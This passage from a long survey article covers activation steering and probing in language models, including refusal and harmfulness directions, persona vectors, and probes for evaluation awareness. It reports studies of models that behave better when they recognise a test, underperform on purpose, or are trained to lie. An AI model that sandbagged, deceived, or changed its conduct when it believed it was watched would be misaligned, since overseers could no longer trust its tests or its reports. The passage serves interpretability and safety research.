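If prompts that ask for JSON have an average value of 12 along u and the current state has a value of 4, the method adds 8u. This raises the state's value to 12, as if the prompt had contained the instruction.

They tested this on four small models, using instructions that a program can check, such as writing in lower case or in a particular language. Without a written instruction, the models complied about 10% of the time by accident, and steering raised this to about 30%. With a written instruction and no steering, they complied between 60% and 90% of the time, and adding steering clearly improved compliance in two of the four. The steering vectors evidently capture part of an instruction, but much less than the written version conveys.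 They did especially badly on an instruction to end with a particular sentence, because the sentence differed in each prompt and averaging blurred the sentences together.

The vectors also contain some subject matter. When Stolfo and colleagues passed them through the output layer, the JSON vector gave high scores to an opening brace and "json". But the vector for replying in Urdu gave high scores to "Islam" and "Pakistan", and the one for Hindi to "Indian" and "raj". This method, called the logit lens, can mislead, but here it suggests that the vector for a language also encodes topics that often occur with that language.

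The same problem appeared more directly when they tried to ban words. They built a vector from the difference of means between requests with and without an instruction such as "ensure the word w does not appear in the answer". Adding it made the forbidden word more likely. An instruction not to say "step" still mentions "step", and the vector captured the mention more strongly than the prohibition. To get the intended effect, they built a vector for including the word and subtracted it.

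Length was easier to control. Adding a brevity vector with increasing strength shortened one reply about a movie plot from 324 words to 228, 203, 81 and finally 23. The story also changed instead of only getting shorter. The hero was first an artist called Alex, then an artist called Leo, then a young woman called Elara. The request was open-ended, so any of these plots was a fair answer.

To measure how steering affects quality, Stolfo and colleagues had GPT-4o write five yes-or-no questions about what a good answer to each request should contain, then counted how many each reply satisfied. Steering usually lowered the score slightly, by about as much as adding the instruction in words, which suggests that much of the loss comes from the constraint itself. In a few cases, the models repeated themselves or wrote nonsense. Steering for two instructions at once, such as length and format, improved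 compliance with both, so these two signals don't interfere too badly.

### Scrambling the frame of a reply

All these vectors come from instructions that researchers chose in advance. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, instead divided the hidden state by how much it varies between prompts, and asked what each part does. His single-author study splits the state into four perpendicular components:

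h = prediction + highest-variance group + next group + remainder

The first is the part of the state that points towards the output-layer vector of the token the model is about to predict. Guda removed this part, then found the 12 directions along which the states for different prompts varied most, and then the 16 directions with the most variance in what was left.

He gave 80 story openings to ten instruction-tuned models and scrambled one group at a time, about 70% of the way through the network. He scrambled each group by applying a fixed random rotation within it at every generated token. A rotation changes where a component points but keeps its length, as when (3, 4) becomes (−4, 3). He compared the new replies with the original ones and counted a "frame shift" when the model produced a different kind of response, such as writing advice instead of a story.

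| Directions scrambled | Frame shifts | Tokens before the first change, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-variance group (12) | 42.3% | 1.2 |
| Next group (16) | 8.8% | 5.6 |
| Top of the remainder (33–51) | 6.5% | 6.5 |
| Random directions (12) | 1.5% | 22.9 |

Given the prompt "The sleek spacecraft emerged from hyperspace, its hull scarred from the journey," Llama 8B normally continued the story. Guda's post about the study shows that scrambling the highest-variance group made the model generate an offer to continue the story after confirming that it had understood the context. Scrambling the next group left the story unchanged for 31 tokens, after which it described the ship's instruments instead of its hull. Changes like this, which put new content in the same frame, made up 77.1% of the results for that group.

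Much of the difference between the two groups could come from when the reply changes, rather than from the first group holding the frame and the second the content. Once a reply has begun as a story, it will probably stay one, so a change at the first word can alter the frame more easily than a later change. The states also vary the most along the first group, so scrambling it probably moves them further than scrambling the second does.

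The way Guda chose the directions is also evidence against a clean split. All 80 prompts were story openings, so the states differed between prompts mainly because the stories differed. In his measurements, the highest-variance group of directions also best distinguished the story categories. Scrambling directions that carry a story's subject therefore changed whether the model told a story, which looks more like mixing than separation. But the altered spacecraft reply still quoted the opening sentence, so the model hadn't lost the subject.

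Guda describes the groups as divisions of a continuum. He tested only one depth, and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, changed its first token more often when he scrambled the second group than the first. The experiment shows that disturbing some directions affects the kind of reply much more than disturbing others, but it doesn't identify a set of directions that sets the frame without affecting content.

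### Chat templates and the assistant persona

In ordinary use, the chat template helps set both the character a chat model adopts and the layout of its reply. The model receives the whole conversation as one text, and the template adds markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. The last marker opens the assistant's turn, and the model has learned to answer after it as a helpful assistant.

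Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this character in the hidden states of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told the models to play 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost, and asked each role the same 240 questions. For each role, they averaged the states over the tokens of the replies. They also did this for replies in the models' default character, and defined

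assistant axis = mean state of the default assistant − mean of the role vectors

Steering the models along a single direction, away from the assistant persona, changed both what they claimed about themselves and how they wrote. Told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. With some steering, it said it was born in São Paulo. With more steering, it wrote portentous fragments about making sense of the world. Llama and Gemma shifted into mystical, poetic prose.

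Subject matter also affects the persona. Lu and colleagues used only the text of the user's latest message to predict where the next reply would fall on the axis, and could explain 53% to 77% of the variance. Requests for code, checklists and practical advice kept the models close to the assistant persona, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature moved them away. A difference of means between ordinary chats and therapy-like chats would therefore pick up persona as well as topic.

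Together, the main directions that distinguish the roles explained 19% to 34% of the variance in ordinary chat replies. Lu and colleagues suggest that the rest probably holds content and syntax. The role directions probably hold some content too, because a ghost and a reviewer answer the same question with different content as well as different wording.

There is also evidence that researchers can control the persona without much damage to content. Lu and colleagues set a minimum value τ for the state's position along the axis v, and changed the state only when it fell below:

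h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

With τ = 5, a state at 7 stays where it is and a state at 3 moves up to 5. Applying this to several layers of Qwen and Llama reduced harmful replies to a set of adversarial role-play prompts by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the layers and τ using results on these same kinds of test, so the trade-off may be worse elsewhere.

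Later training apparently attached the assistant persona to human characters that the models had already learned from text. Base models have no chat template with an assistant's turn, so Lu and colleagues gave them unfinished sentences such as "My job is to" and steered them with the axis from the tuned models. The completions shifted towards therapists, consultants and other helpful people.

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) studies single traits instead of whole characters. It derives vectors for evil, sycophancy and making things up by contrasting a model's internal states when told to show the trait with its states when told to suppress it, as *Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains. The traits mix content with manner. Making things up concerns what a reply says, while *Steering at the Source* (2026) defines a "passionate" persona by its zeal and its "vivid, enthusiastic language", so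 a vector for that persona should contain both.

Persona directions also help explain why training a model on a narrow task can affect its replies on other topics. According to *Where is the Mind?*, fine-tuning a model on insecure code moves it along the "evil" direction because that is easier than learning a separate habit for code. The trait then shows up in conversations unrelated to programming.

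### Harmfulness and refusal

Refusal is the clearest case of researchers separating a control signal from a property of the content. To build the usual refusal vector, they subtract the mean state for harmless requests from the mean state for harmful ones. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), for example, uses 450 requests of each kind, all in the same chat format, and takes the state at the last token. The harmful requests are also the ones the model usually refuses, so the vector could represent the harm, the refusal or both.

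Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found different directions for harmfulness and refusal. Steering along the harmfulness direction can make a model interpret a harmless request as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tends to make it refuse without changing its judgement of the request. They also found that a model may refuse a request it judges harmless.

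*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) gives later support for the distinction between harmfulness and refusal. It takes the harmfulness direction from the tokens of the request and the refusal direction from a later position, where the model determines how to reply. In GPT-OSS, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only 0.16.

That figure alone would be weak evidence, because different directions could represent the same information at different positions, and Nadaf's work on function vectors shows that the angle between vectors is a poor guide to their effects. The steering results are more convincing, since the two directions change different things. Even so, the refusal direction may act partly on wording. One of the tests asked models to answer "Certainly" or "No". In a LessWrong discussion of the work, Zhao and colleagues said that without this request,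 a model steered towards refusal might decline to answer or still say something like "No". A push towards negative replies could produce either response.

A request's harmfulness depends on what it says, so a faithful translation should preserve it, while refusal concerns only the model's reply. Zhao and colleagues point out that people have often used the refusal direction to predict harmfulness. A detector built this way can flag a harmless request as harmful when the model refuses it.

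## Can style and tone be changed without changing content?

Researchers can make a model refuse a request without changing its assessment of the request. They want similar control over style and tone, so that a reply becomes angrier, simpler or more formal while its facts stay the same. Gentle steering often nearly achieves this. Stronger steering makes models produce made-up facts that suit the new tone, and even stronger steering makes the text incoherent.

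### Building a style vector

Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024), in *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, built vectors for sentiment, six emotions and Shakespearean English. They ran labelled texts through Alpaca-7B, an early chat model based on Meta's LLaMA. At each layer, they computed a difference-of-means vector by subtracting the mean state for texts in all the other styles from the mean state for texts in the target style. They then steered the model with this vector multiplied by a steering coefficient, λ. Because the method subtracts all the other styles at once, it doesn't require knowing which style the model would have used on its own. It also doesn't need matched pairs of texts. For example, the positive and negative restaurant reviews used for the sentiment vector described different meals at different restaurants.

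Konen and colleagues steered at layers 18 to 20 because classifiers could distinguish positive from negative reviews almost perfectly there, though they did well from the third layer onwards. They used 49 prompts that invite a personal answer, such as "Describe a piece of artwork", and 50 factual ones, such as "Who painted the Mona Lisa?". Steering changed the sentiment of the personal answers but hardly affected that of the factual ones. A sentiment score can't establish whether style vectors leave facts unchanged, because the wrong answer "Michelangelo" is as neutral as the correct answer "Leonardo da Vinci". When λ was too large, the model sometimes wrote nonsense.

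### What readers notice as the coefficient rises

In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) had people judge the steered texts, whereas most earlier steering experiments had used software. They steered a version of Llama 3 8B towards six emotions at every layer, with λ between 0 and 0.35, on 19 prompts such as "Describe a typical day for a family in the 1980s". Each of 190 native English speakers rated 48 texts for the strength of each emotion and for comprehensibility, on scales from 0 to 7. The table gives the average ratings for three of the emotions.

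| λ | Disgust | Clarity of those texts | Fear | Clarity | Anger | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 5.83 | 0.85 | 5.79 | 0.91 | 5.91 |
| 0.15 | 1.98 | 5.70 | 2.17 | 5.69 | 1.63 | 5.66 |
| 0.25 | 4.54 | 4.66 | 4.03 | 5.22 | 2.95 | 5.16 |
| 0.35 | 4.86 | 2.77 | 4.80 | 4.11 | 3.10 | 4.10 |

Diallo and colleagues conclude that steering works without loss of clarity up to a strength (λ) of about 0.15, but at that strength readers rated disgust at only 2 out of 7. Most of the increase in disgust came at strengths where the text was already getting harder to follow. Fear rose with less loss of clarity. A λ of 0.25 raised it to 4.03 and lowered clarity by about half a point. Surprise didn't increase at any strength.

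The vectors also affected emotions they didn't target. With λ at 0.25, the anger vector raised the disgust rating from 0.70 to 2.57, almost as high as the anger rating. The vector may encode both emotions, or readers may perceive some disgust in angry texts.

In the examples Diallo and colleagues published, steering with emotion vectors changed the content as well as the style. They compare style to a filter over the same content, but they didn't ask readers whether the content had stayed the same. In the unsteered text, a 1980s family has bacon for breakfast, the father works in an office, and everyone laughs at a sitcom after dinner. With the anger vector, the children wear the same clothes every day because their parents can't afford new ones, and the mother washes the laundry by hand because they have no washing machine. With the sadness vector, the family is also poor, and the father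 works long hours in a factory. With the joy vector, the children have new toys.

Any of these families is a reasonable answer to such an open prompt, and a second unsteered reply might have described another family. But the changes all fit the emotion. A story with an angry or sad tone usually includes something to be angry or sad about, so the model may be following a pattern in ordinary writing.

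### Invented facts in summaries

Content is easier to check in a summary because it can be compared with the source text. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 models as they summarised chats, news articles and scientific papers. They built each steering vector from 100 pairs of texts, written to differ mainly in the property they wanted to control. In one check, they steered for readability, where negative strengths make the wording more complex, and had a language model score 250 summaries from 0 to 1.

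| Strength | Simplicity | Faithfulness to the source | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| −1 | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.45 |

At a steering strength of −1, the wording became far more complex, while faithfulness fell by only 0.04. This is good evidence that steering can change style a great deal while leaving content nearly intact. At ±2, faithfulness dropped to about 0.7 and the writing broke down.

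Sentiment was harder to change without changing the content. At high steering strengths, the models first made up facts that suited the requested sentiment, and then repeated words associated with it. One article reported that the airline Finnair had faced criticism over its claim that it didn't fly through Ukrainian airspace. Llama 1B, the smallest of the Llama models, summarised this reasonably well without steering. With positive steering at a strength of 1.5, it wrote that Finnair "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers". Readability vectors caused fewer invented facts.

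Larger models did better. Qwen 32B summarised a chat between John and his teacher Cassandra at strengths of −1 and 1, and both summaries kept the homework, the trouble at work and the plan to go for drinks. But one described John as full of "simmering resentment" and the other as "open to solutions". Those are different claims about John, so the sentiment of a summary is partly content.

Braun and colleagues found that moderate steering had little effect on properties they weren't trying to change, except that steering for toxicity also made the sentiment more negative. Steering for negative sentiment didn't make the text more toxic, presumably because toxic remarks are nearly always negative but most negative remarks aren't toxic.

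Asking for a style in the prompt barely reduced quality. But in Llama 1B, prompting raised the sentiment score only from −0.08 to 0.27, while steering at a strength of 2 raised it to 0.79. A fair test of whether prompting changes sentiment more cleanly would compare quality at the same level of sentiment. Combining prompting with mild steering gave the best compromise between sentiment and quality. In Gemma 12B, steering at a strength of 0.5 with a suitable prompt changed sentiment about as much as steering at 1.5 without one.

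### Content pollution

A style vector can also pick up the subject matter of the texts used to compute it, just as the vector for legal texts picked up formality. Wang, Yao and Chen (2026), in *Causal-Steer*, call this content pollution. The usual remedy is a parallel corpus, in which every text exists in both styles, but such corpora are expensive and rare for properties like conceptual difficulty. Even a careful rewrite may add or drop a point, and the vector will then include that difference.

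Wang and colleagues try to avoid parallel texts by comparing two versions of the model on the same text:

1. They train a LoRA, a small set of extra weights that modifies a frozen model, on texts in each style. The training pulls the internal vectors of texts in the same style together and pushes those of different styles apart.
2. They run the same text d through the model with and without these extra weights and subtract: Δ(d) = state with the LoRA − state without it. Whatever the text itself contributes to both states should cancel.
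3. They reverse the sign of the differences for the opposite style and keep only the eight directions in which the differences vary most. They then take the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the differences. Unusual texts affect it less than they would affect a mean.

The resulting vector changed the difficulty of Qwen2.5-7B's explanations more than any other method that Wang and colleagues compared in both directions. On a ten-point scale, difficulty was 8.4 when they steered towards complexity and 2.8 when they steered towards simplicity. An ordinary difference-of-means vector, averaged over all the tokens of a reply, gave 8.0 and 2.9. Removing only the same-text comparison, the step meant to remove content, gave 7.9 and 2.9. Using only the last token of each reply gave 4.3 and 4.7, so the vector no longer controlled difficulty. The method's success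 therefore comes mostly from averaging over whole replies, and much less from the same-text comparison.

Running the same text twice cancels the content of that text, but not any content that the LoRA has learned. If the formal training texts are about tax, the LoRA can learn to push every input towards tax, and that push will appear in every difference. The two later steps may not remove it, because they are designed to keep what the differences share. The Bible classifier similarly relied on subject matter whenever that helped it tell two translations apart.

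The steered answers also differ in content. Wang and colleagues asked a model whether electric and magnetic fields influence time and space. When steered towards simplicity, the model answered that such fields "do not directly change spacetime". When steered towards complexity, it answered that they contribute to the curvature of spacetime, which is correct under general relativity. The simple answer denies the main point of the complex one, so it isn't just a plainer wording. The complex answers averaged 8.6 out of 10 for scientific accuracy, and the simple ones averaged 6.9.

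Formality and difficulty also rose together when Wang and colleagues steered with vectors for both. They attribute this to the natural link between advanced ideas and formal language.

### Changing one behaviour moves others

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, measured side effects on a larger scale. They steered three small models to be more harmful, less biased or less prone to making things up, using five methods, and tested each steered model on 17 datasets. They define entanglement by its effect on behaviour:

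entanglement = √(average of (score after steering − score before)²)

The average covers all datasets outside the steered area. If scores on four such datasets change by 0, 0, 3 and −4 points, the entanglement is √(25/4) = 2.5 points. Squaring gives large changes extra weight and treats improvements the same as losses.

Calling two behaviours "mixed" because they change together is a looser use of the word than when it means overlap or interaction inside the model. Behaviours can change together because their directions overlap, because the vector contains both, or because one leads to the other.

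Social behaviours, such as flattering users or claiming human traits, changed the most, along with moral and political judgements. Scores for social behaviour fell by as much as 76%. Entanglement for reasoning stayed below 2% in every case. Some effects were hard to predict. For example, steering against one kind of made-up answer moved Gemma-2-2B's answers on politics to the left and Llama-3.1-8B's to the right.

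By default, Siu and colleagues discarded vectors that greatly changed a model's predictions on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, steering was at least as effective for harmfulness and made-up answers, but entanglement often more than doubled. Applying the vector only to inputs that resembled the target kept most of the effect and reduced side effects, but it worked poorly for bias.

The results are relevant to tone because flattery and a human-like manner were among the behaviours that changed most easily, though none of the targeted behaviours is a style. The results also suggest that a model's manner can change considerably while it keeps its reasoning scores.

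### Steering only a few attention heads

One way to reduce the side effects is to steer a smaller part of the model, since a vector added to the residual stream can disturb information unrelated to style. *Steering at the Source* looked for the place where a persona first enters the stream. It built difference-of-means vectors for six personas, from "humorous" to "evil", in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and followed them through the layers. In each model, the direction changed abruptly after one attention layer and then stayed much the same.

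To find out which heads in that layer were responsible, they calculated for each head

contribution = (persona vector in the head's output) · (persona vector in the whole layer's output)

In each model, the same three heads scored highly for all six personas, and the researchers call them style modulation heads. Switching off these and other high-scoring heads sharply weakened the personas the models had been told to adopt, but had little effect on coherence or general knowledge. Switching off random heads didn't weaken the personas.

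They then compared steering at different places in the model by measuring how strongly a persona could show while coherence stayed above 80 out of 100. For "humorous" in Qwen, steering the three heads gave an average strength of 61 out of 100, compared with 18 for steering the residual stream at the end of the layer. Across six personas, each strengthened and suppressed, steering the heads worked best in 11 of 12 cases for Qwen and 9 of 12 for Llama. The three exceptions in Llama were strengthening "evil", sycophancy and making things up, which concern what a reply says at least as much as how it says it. In two larger models, similar heads were spread over several layers.

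This is good evidence that it matters where the intervention is made. It is weaker evidence that the heads contain only style, because the coherence score measures clarity and the absence of confusion, and a clear reply can still have different content. Multiple-choice knowledge tests don't reliably show whether the content of replies has changed either. Under residual-stream steering, scores on one such test mostly changed by less than half a percentage point, even when the models' replies had become incoherent.

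### Taking a vector apart

Hiramatsu and colleagues intervene in the usual place but try to clean up the vector, using a method they call Steering Vector Dissection. The biomedical vector they built by contrast with general instruction-following text is a good test case.

One method matches each token's hidden state in medical texts with the most similar state in general texts and subtracts one from the other. It then trains a sparse autoencoder on the thousands of small difference vectors this produces, with a dictionary of only 16 directions, about four of which are active at a time. To find out what each direction does, the model is steered with it and another language model describes the change. Directions that are irrelevant, unclear or redundant are discarded.

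The original vector had apparently combined four directions found in one layer of Qwen2.5-7B. Three concerned the subjects of cell signalling, medical treatment and disease. The fourth made the model frame any topic in terms of studies and findings, which is closer to a style.

To measure how consistent each direction was, Hiramatsu and colleagues steered replies to 128 unrelated instructions and compared the concepts that appeared in them. For the medical data, the average similarity was 0.14 to 0.21 for the original vectors and 0.33 to 0.46 for the separated directions. Part of this improvement comes from discarding the worst directions. Applying the same selection to randomly chosen difference vectors also raised consistency, though usually by less.

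Removing an unwanted direction r of length 1 from a vector v takes one subtraction:

cleaned vector = v − (v · r)·r

Hiramatsu and colleagues tried this on refusal. It had a large effect in one of four combinations of model and layer, and little or no effect in the others. They didn't directly test whether dissection can remove content pollution, which would mean removing the subject matter from a style vector. Subtracting r can also remove some of the style, if the style itself points partly along r, as it would if formality and law overlap in the model.

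### Three possible causes and a test

The side effects could come from the examples used to build the vector, from pushing hidden states outside their normal range, or from the way the model represents style and content. The evidence suggests that each contributes to different problems.

Steering seems to reduce coherence mostly by pushing hidden states outside their usual range. If the cause were unwanted content mixed into the steering vector, the harm should grow in proportion to the vector's strength. For example, if a vector contains 0.3 units of law for every unit of formality, doubling it doubles both. But comprehensibility stayed nearly flat up to a steering strength (λ) of about 0.15 and then fell. Braun and colleagues also attribute the loss of quality to unusual hidden states. When they stopped steering tokens whose states were already further along the direction than the average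 positive example, quality suffered less, though the steering also had less effect.

The choice of examples and method better explains why side effects vary so much within one model. In Llama-3.1-8B, Siu and colleagues used two methods to reduce unsupported factual claims. One also made the model contradict its source text less often, while the other made it do so more often. Both methods were used on the same model, so its representation can't be the whole explanation. One method took its vector from multiple-choice prompts and the other didn't, which may matter because such vectors can carry a lot of information about format.

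Braun found something similar when he built vectors for the same behaviour from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, so much of each vector was probably incidental to the behaviour. However, behaviours that were hard to steer with one type of prompt tended to be hard to steer with the others. Steering was also less reliable when the positive and negative examples overlapped along the vector. This suggests that some behaviours don't correspond to a single direction in the model, although the examples could also be the cause.

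There is less evidence about the representation itself. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compares steering against social stereotypes in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed the stereotypes in pretrained models, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned ones. The paper suggests that fine-tuning confines hidden states to fewer directions, which entangles unrelated behaviours. Entanglement could also explain why models invent facts that fit a tone. For example, a model might store angry wording and grievances together.

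One experiment could distinguish the three causes. Researchers would collect several hundred casual passages, write a formal version of each, and have people confirm that the meaning is the same. They would also write questions about the facts in each passage. They would then build one vector from the matched pairs, a second from unmatched formal and casual texts, and a third from two random halves of the casual passages. After scaling all three to the same length, they would steer the model with each vector at several strengths as it restates the passages, and use the questions to check whether the facts are still correct.

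| Main cause | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Examples | The unmatched vector changes facts even at low strength, and the matched one doesn't |
| Range | All three vectors do little harm at first, then damage facts and fluency at a similar length |
| Representation | The matched vector changes facts at low strength, by different amounts for different passages |

Researchers could also add the matched vector to the model's hidden state for a casual passage and compare the result with the hidden state for its formal rewrite. If the difference between the two states varies systematically with the subject of the passage, style and content interact, and no single style vector is right for every text.

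## How do probes mistake format for meaning?

Unmatched examples can put unwanted subject matter into a steering vector, and they cause a similar problem for probes. Researchers have examined this problem closely for evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, safety tests are a poor guide to how it treats real users. Asking the model whether it is being tested would reveal the test, so researchers have tried to detect this recognition in its hidden states.

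In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built a probe for evaluation awareness in Llama-3.3-70B. They used questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM eval process?", recorded the hidden state at the answer, once for Yes and once for No, and took the average difference as a direction for evaluation. They then measured how well this direction separated "testing" prompts from "deployment" prompts in an existing dataset, using the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen deployment prompt. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Their direction scored 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction, 0.584 for the prompt's length and 0.598 for the number of special characters.

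Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation, but a direction that responded only to layout would also score well, because the test prompts in that dataset are multiple-choice questions and the deployment prompts are requests from real users. They noticed that the prompts the probe classified as tests often had more structure or formatting. When they told the model to do badly on purpose, steering with the probe's direction restored less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt restored 83%.

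### What a high score leaves open

A probe learns whatever separates its examples. If every test prompt is multiple choice and every ordinary prompt is free text, the labels "test" and "multiple choice" apply to exactly the same prompts, so no score on such data can show which one the probe detects. The same correlation problem made a "legal" vector point mostly towards formality.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows this with a probe for truth. In its game, the prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained the probe to read the secret value using only conversations with allies, where that value always matches the answer the model should give. He calls this perfect aliasing. In a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned by reward to lie to rivals, the probe's AUROC on conversations with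 rivals was 0.006. It almost always ranked 0s above 1s, as we would expect if it was reading the answer the model should give.

Probes that Jayabahu trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same hidden states, so we can't conclude from the 0.006 alone that the model had hidden or lost the truth. But these probes also had about twice as many examples, and they may have read a copy of the value in the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, he compared two probes that were both 100% accurate on new conversations with allies. On the same conversations with rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

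An older safeguard deals with a different weakness. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worried that a powerful probe might learn a task by itself, with little help from the representation. They studied probes that identify parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Random tags follow no linguistic rule, so the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which tag. They then calculated

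selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A small neural network probe scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control task, for a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, for a selectivity of 26 points. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network could have learned almost any assignment of tags to words.

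Control tasks can detect a probe that memorises, but not one that reads the wrong feature. For example, hidden states encode multiple-choice layout. If that layout always accompanied the target property, a linear probe that reads layout would have high selectivity, because it would do well on the real labels and badly on random ones. The claim in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that high selectivity indicates that "the representation genuinely encodes the target property" is therefore too strong when another property always accompanies the target.

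### Crossing context with format

To find out which feature a probe reads, one has to separate the two. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, did this for Llama-3.1-8B with four sets of prompts:

- Test questions in benchmark format came from standard tests of knowledge, science and mathematics.
- User requests in free form came from ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
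- User requests in benchmark format were the ShareGPT requests again, after another model had rewritten them as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.
- Test material in free form consisted of opening lines from MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogue.

She trained a standard probe on only the first two sets, as earlier studies had effectively done, and a balanced probe on all four. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as "evaluation" at layer 24.

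| Probe | Test, benchmark format | Test, free form | User request, free form | User request, benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Balanced | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe followed the format almost perfectly, and the results were nearly the same at other layers. Devbunova ruled out several other explanations, including prompt length, which she matched across the two training sets. When she had the user requests rewritten in a formal, academic tone but without the benchmark layout, the probe classified about 0% of them as evaluation. Some of the benchmark rewrites accidentally included an answer, and removing these answers raised the share classified as evaluation from 55–70% to about 94%.

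The balanced probe's success is less conclusive because Devbunova tested it on new prompts from the same four sources. Balanced training removed the format shortcut, but the probe may have learned to recognise the sources instead. It classified every opening line of dialogue as evaluation, although these lines contain little to suggest a test. Neither probe classified any prompts from AdvBench or HarmBench as evaluation, although both datasets are collections of harmful requests for testing safety.

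A more basic objection is that the 94.5% may not be errors. When a user's request is laid out as an exam question, a model might reasonably represent it as a test, even though the request is labeled "deployment" because of where it came from.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tried to label prompts by whether the model itself recognised them as tests. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its reply whenever it recognised a test. It did so for 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but only 5.0% of HarmBench requests, so the model itself relied heavily on exam-like cues. The system prompt also changed how often the symbol appeared, which a probe that reads only format would miss. Saying that this was an evaluation raised the rate on HarmBench to 94.3%, and saying that it was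 not lowered the rate on MMLU to 0.1%.

Donnelly and colleagues then tested whether ten linear probes could predict the symbol. The best had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four datasets, and those built from contrasting statements about evaluation and deployment had medians between 0.45 and 0.56. One of these reached 0.931 on a single dataset, but every prompt in that dataset began with either "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. The other results may understate what probes can do, because Donnelly and colleagues built them on the original model and applied them to the retrained one.

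### Thirty-six ways to announce a test

Researchers have also used probe scores to compare models. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluation awareness rises with size across 15 models, from 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) covers 11 models and finds that within a model family, evaluation awareness often falls with size or follows no steady trend.

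*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) shows that the wording of the prompts can produce either result. Noël wrote six paragraphs that present a task as an evaluation and six that present it as ordinary use, then put each of the 36 possible pairs around the same task text. For each pair, he built a difference-of-means vector and scored it on the dataset that Nguyen and colleagues used. The score was the largest distance of the AUROC from 0.5 at any layer, as in the earlier studies.

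The table shows the scores of four Qwen2.5 models for three of these pairs. All three pairs use the same evaluation framing, which describes a trial monitored by human supervisors, and differ only in the framing for ordinary use.

| Framing for ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a job for a user | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
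| A model answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Across all 36 pairs, the correlation, which Noël calculated using the logarithm of the number of parameters, ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative. Four models are very few for a correlation, but the pattern isn't just noise. When he split the scoring prompts in half, the slopes from the two halves correlated at 0.78. The correlation was also positive for some pairs and negative for others in two further model families, one with models of up to 32 billion parameters.

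The directions also depended on the framing. Two directions from the same pair of framings but different task texts had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while those from different pairs of framings averaged 0.37. Noël attributes 27% of the variance in the directions to a part that all the framings share, 40% to the particular evaluation framing and 32% to the particular framing for ordinary use. The shared part could be a general representation of being under evaluation, or anything else that distinguishes the two groups of paragraphs.

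The model explained only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. Much more came from models reacting differently to different framings, so the ranking of the models depended on which framings he used. The reliability of a comparison between models is

reliability = M / (M + F/k + I/n + R/(k·n))

where M is the variance between models, F is the variance from models reacting differently to different framings, I is the same for different sets of scoring prompts, and R is the rest. The number of framings is k and the number of sets of prompts is n. With one of each, the reliability was 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. Since F is about 13 times I, unlimited scoring prompts would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited framings would raise it to 0.54. Noël estimates that a comparison needs about nine framings to reach 0.80, a conventional standard, and even that assumes the models differ as much as published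 scores suggest.

These numbers come from paragraphs that Noël wrote, whereas both Manek and Chaudhary and colleagues built their directions from answers to short questions. Noël's range of correlations shows how much such scores can vary, but it doesn't prove that wording is why the two studies disagree.

### A direction with its meaning removed

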